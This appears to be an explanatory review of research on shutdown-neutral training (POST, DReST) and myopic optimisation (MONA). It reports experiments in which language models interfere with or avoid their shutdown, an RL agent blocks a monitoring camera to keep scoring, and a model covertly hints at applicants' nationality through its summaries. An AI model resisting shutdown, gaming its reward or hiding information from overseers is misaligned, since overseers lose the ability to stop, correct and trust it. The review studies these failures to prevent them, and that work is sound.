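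For a revised version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices, each offering a good and a bad short episode and a good and a bad long one. Before training, Qwen chose a long episode 99.5% of the time and Llama 78.9%. After training, both chose a long episode about half the time and almost never chose a bad option.

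The more important test used 500 prompts of a kind the models hadn't been trained on. As in the table of early and late stops, a model could raise its expected score by interfering with its shutdown time, but doing so would lower its score at each length.

| Model | Mean probability of interfering, before and after | Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
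| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53.0% → 0% |

If the training had only made the models more random, both probabilities would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's passed 0.5 and Llama's moved further from it. The first version of the paper had weaker evidence. In that version, a smaller Llama model trained with an ordinary reward chose to influence a human overseer in 91% of cases, while one trained with DReST did so in 47%, about the rate expected from choosing randomly between the two options.

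The remaining probabilities are high for a safety measure. If the models sampled their answers and faced ten such choices independently, Qwen would have a 97% chance of interfering at least once, and Llama a 92% chance. If they always gave their most likely answer, they would almost never interfere. Whether the method works could therefore depend on how randomly the model picks its words, a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons.

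Before DReST training, both models also showed some willingness to interfere. Interfering gave them a higher expected score, so this needn't mean that they valued staying on. We also can't tell from the experiment whether training on long tasks contributed, because it includes no comparison with the models before their earlier training.

Llama seems to have learned something slightly different from neutrality. It tended to avoid influencing its shutdown even when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it at every length. Qwen came closer to the intended pattern, interfering when that improved its score at each length and staying nearly indifferent when interfering had no effect on its score.

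### The price of ignoring length

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. It compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best within each trajectory length but ignores chances to make a better length more likely.

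In the coin grid, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the far coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Choosing evenly between two lengths loses at most half of the available value, but choosing evenly among ten could lose nearly 90%. The experiments' measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be a more intuitive measure.

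The criticism is weaker when the agent can't be sure when it will be shut down. It then behaves as if each shutdown time had a fixed weight that the agent couldn't change. Developers can put most of the weight on late shutdowns, and the agent will make investments that take a long time to produce benefits.

A neutral agent will also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 dollar honestly or steal 2, and will earn another 100 later if it is still running. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it only 1% likely. The expected total is about 100 dollars for working and 3 for stealing. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing leaves it with more money if it is shut down early (2 dollars instead of 1) and if it isn't (102 instead of 101). Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to treat theft as bad. That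 is a reasonable answer for a small theft but not for harm that nobody can undo.

Whether POST is worth the tax depends on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through mathematics problems learned that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When clear instructions work, they impose a much smaller tax than POST. However, Thornley intends POST as a backstop for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and who might not follow instructions.

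### Can an agent with gaps keep a plan?

Because a POST agent doesn't rank episodes of different lengths, it could end up with a worse result step by step. Suppose it has a short episode with 2 coins in hand. It can swap this for a long episode with 4 coins, and then swap that for a short episode with 1. It has no preference in either case, so it chooses at random and ends up with 1 coin a quarter of the time. Yet it always prefers 2 coins to 1 when the episodes are the same length. The agent has reversed its plan even though its preference between the two short episodes never changed.

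Thornley's rule from his reply to coherence arguments prevents this. An agent following the rule never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it refuses the single coin after turning down 2. It can still go back and forth between the original two episodes if it loses nothing by switching. If it loses something with each switch, returning to the short episode would give it less than it first turned down, so the rule makes it stay with the long one.

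One objection is that the rule is a kind of resolute choice, so it brings back the plan-keeping that the proposal seemed to relax. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, but Thornley replies that engineers need only care whether an agent can follow the rule.

The rule governs the agent's own choices, so sticking to a plan in this sense isn't resistance, but it could lead to resistance. Suppose the agent has turned down the short episode with 2 coins and is on its way to the 4 coins when an operator asks it to stop with only 1. If the agent treats complying as choosing a short episode with 1 coin, the rule forbids it to comply.

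Thornley's account also addresses this. Outside toy examples, nearly every option leaves some chance of every shutdown time. A neutral agent has no preferential gaps between such options because it scores them all with the same fixed weights, so it doesn't need the rule. It doesn't interfere with the operator because interfering would leave it somewhat worse off at each shutdown time.

Even without gaps, the agent isn't fully consistent over time. Suppose it has 2 coins, and a toss will decide whether a later step brings 3 more or nothing. If the toss goes well, operators will stop the agent before that step with probability 80%; otherwise, they will let it run. Before the toss, the agent can build a device that would lower that probability to 20%.

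| | Average score if stopped early | Average score if stopped late |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 2 | 2.5 |
| Device | 2 | 3.33 |

The device improves the average for late stops only because a larger share of the episodes that last that long now have good news. So before the toss, the agent builds the device if it loses no reward by doing so. Once the news is good, a late stop is worth 5 and an early one 2 with or without the device, so the agent would give up no reward for it. The risk-averse gambler who changes plan after tails is inconsistent in the same way.

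A neutral agent can therefore have a reason to precommit to resisting shutdown. Soares and colleagues found this "managing the news" in their own proposal. Thornley accepts that it happens but expects the cost of precommitting to deter most agents. With equal weight on early and late stops, the agent in this example won't build the device if it costs more than about 0.4 coins.

### Rewarding each step for its promise

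Developers can also shorten the stretch of time over which rewards influence an action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They designed it to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, when the hack takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. In MONA, an action gets credit only for

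immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model, but has to give the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

An agent trained on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval can still carry out a long plan, as Skalse and Abate's gym example shows. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. An agent trained on immediate rewards alone would never buy. Suppose an overseer correctly predicts the later rewards and gives buying an approval of −16 + 30 = 14 and exercising an approval of 30. Buying then scores 13 and exercising scores 14, against 0 for going home, so the agent does both. If the overseer thinks the benefits are worth only 10, buying scores −7 and the agent goes home, although the full plan is worth 13.

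An agent trained only on immediate reward looks one step ahead at every step, and this moving horizon makes its objective time-inconsistent. Adding the overseer's approval to the reward fixes this if all of the overseer's estimates come from one accurate valuation of the future. Choosing the best-scoring action at each step then follows Bellman's recursion, with the overseer's forecast in place of the computed value. But if the overseer favours the cheap connecting flight at step one and the direct flight at step six, the agent will learn to switch.

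Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes certain *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. When an ordinary agent acts, it has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval. Under MONA, if the flight agent mutes its user at step five, the ticket it gets at step ten does not raise the score for muting. The agent learns to mute only if the overseer approves of muting, or if the agent can mislead the overseer about what it is doing.

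The method protects only against hacks that take more than one step. If the agent could mute the user and pay for the ticket in a single command, the reward for the ticket would also reinforce the muting. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

### The camera that ends the episode

One MONA experiment is close to a test of interruption. An agent in a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push one box in front of the camera to keep the episode going and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original team's released data.

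| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The ordinary agent learned to block the camera that would have stopped it, and the MONA agent didn't. However, the ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the experiment shows that MONA can pass on good judgement but doesn't show where developers would get it. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it blocked the camera when the horizon was too long.

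Approval also has to be independent of results. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries under ordinary training, but not under MONA. The hints came back when the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision.

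A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy unless its overseer can recognise it as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who thought so would have withheld approval, and the agent wouldn't have learned the move. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought monitoring was enough for those systems.

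Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned model, as developers would have to do in practice. The best version never blocked the camera, but it delivered the box as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low rate probably reflects too little training more than a flaw in learned approval. An agent that rarely finishes its task also gives little evidence of safety. Heath took the figures for ordinary training and ideal approval from the original runs, so they aren't a new replication.

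### Which pressure each method removes

Neither method removes everything that outcome rewards can teach.

| Training | Does it reward keeping a good plan? | Does it reward preventing a stop? | Does it reward preventing a new instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Yes, if reversals lower the score | Yes, if stops lower the score | Yes, if new instructions lower the score |
| POST | Yes, within each length | Not at a cost, with few exceptions | Yes, as with an outcome reward |
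| MONA | Only if the overseer does | Only if the overseer does | Only if the overseer does |

A POST agent could be safe to switch off and still try to keep its user from changing the task. When the user asks for a train, nobody shuts the agent down, so the episodes with and without the message can have the same length, and POST allows the agent to prefer one to the other. Muting the user can therefore still raise the agent's expected score.

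MONA covers both cases but also weakens the useful pressure. If the agent drops a good flight at step six, training no longer penalizes that choice for the missing ticket at step ten. The overseer has to notice that the change was pointless, which requires distinguishing a plan reversal from a plan revision. An overseer who approves every sensible-looking step might let the agent switch between two equally good flights until it runs out of time.

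Both methods still need testing on long tasks. Cullen and colleagues tested language models that made one choice per prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues tested language models that took two steps per episode. The camera grid allows up to 50 steps, but its agents aren't language models.

Some easier changes leave the outcome reward in place. Dropping interrupted rollouts from training removes the direct penalty for being stopped. A utility-indifference bonus gives the agent extra reward to offset what it loses when its goal changes, and training on altered tasks reduces its habit of pursuing the old goal. A developer could combine any of these with POST, which would still need a method like these to handle redirection.
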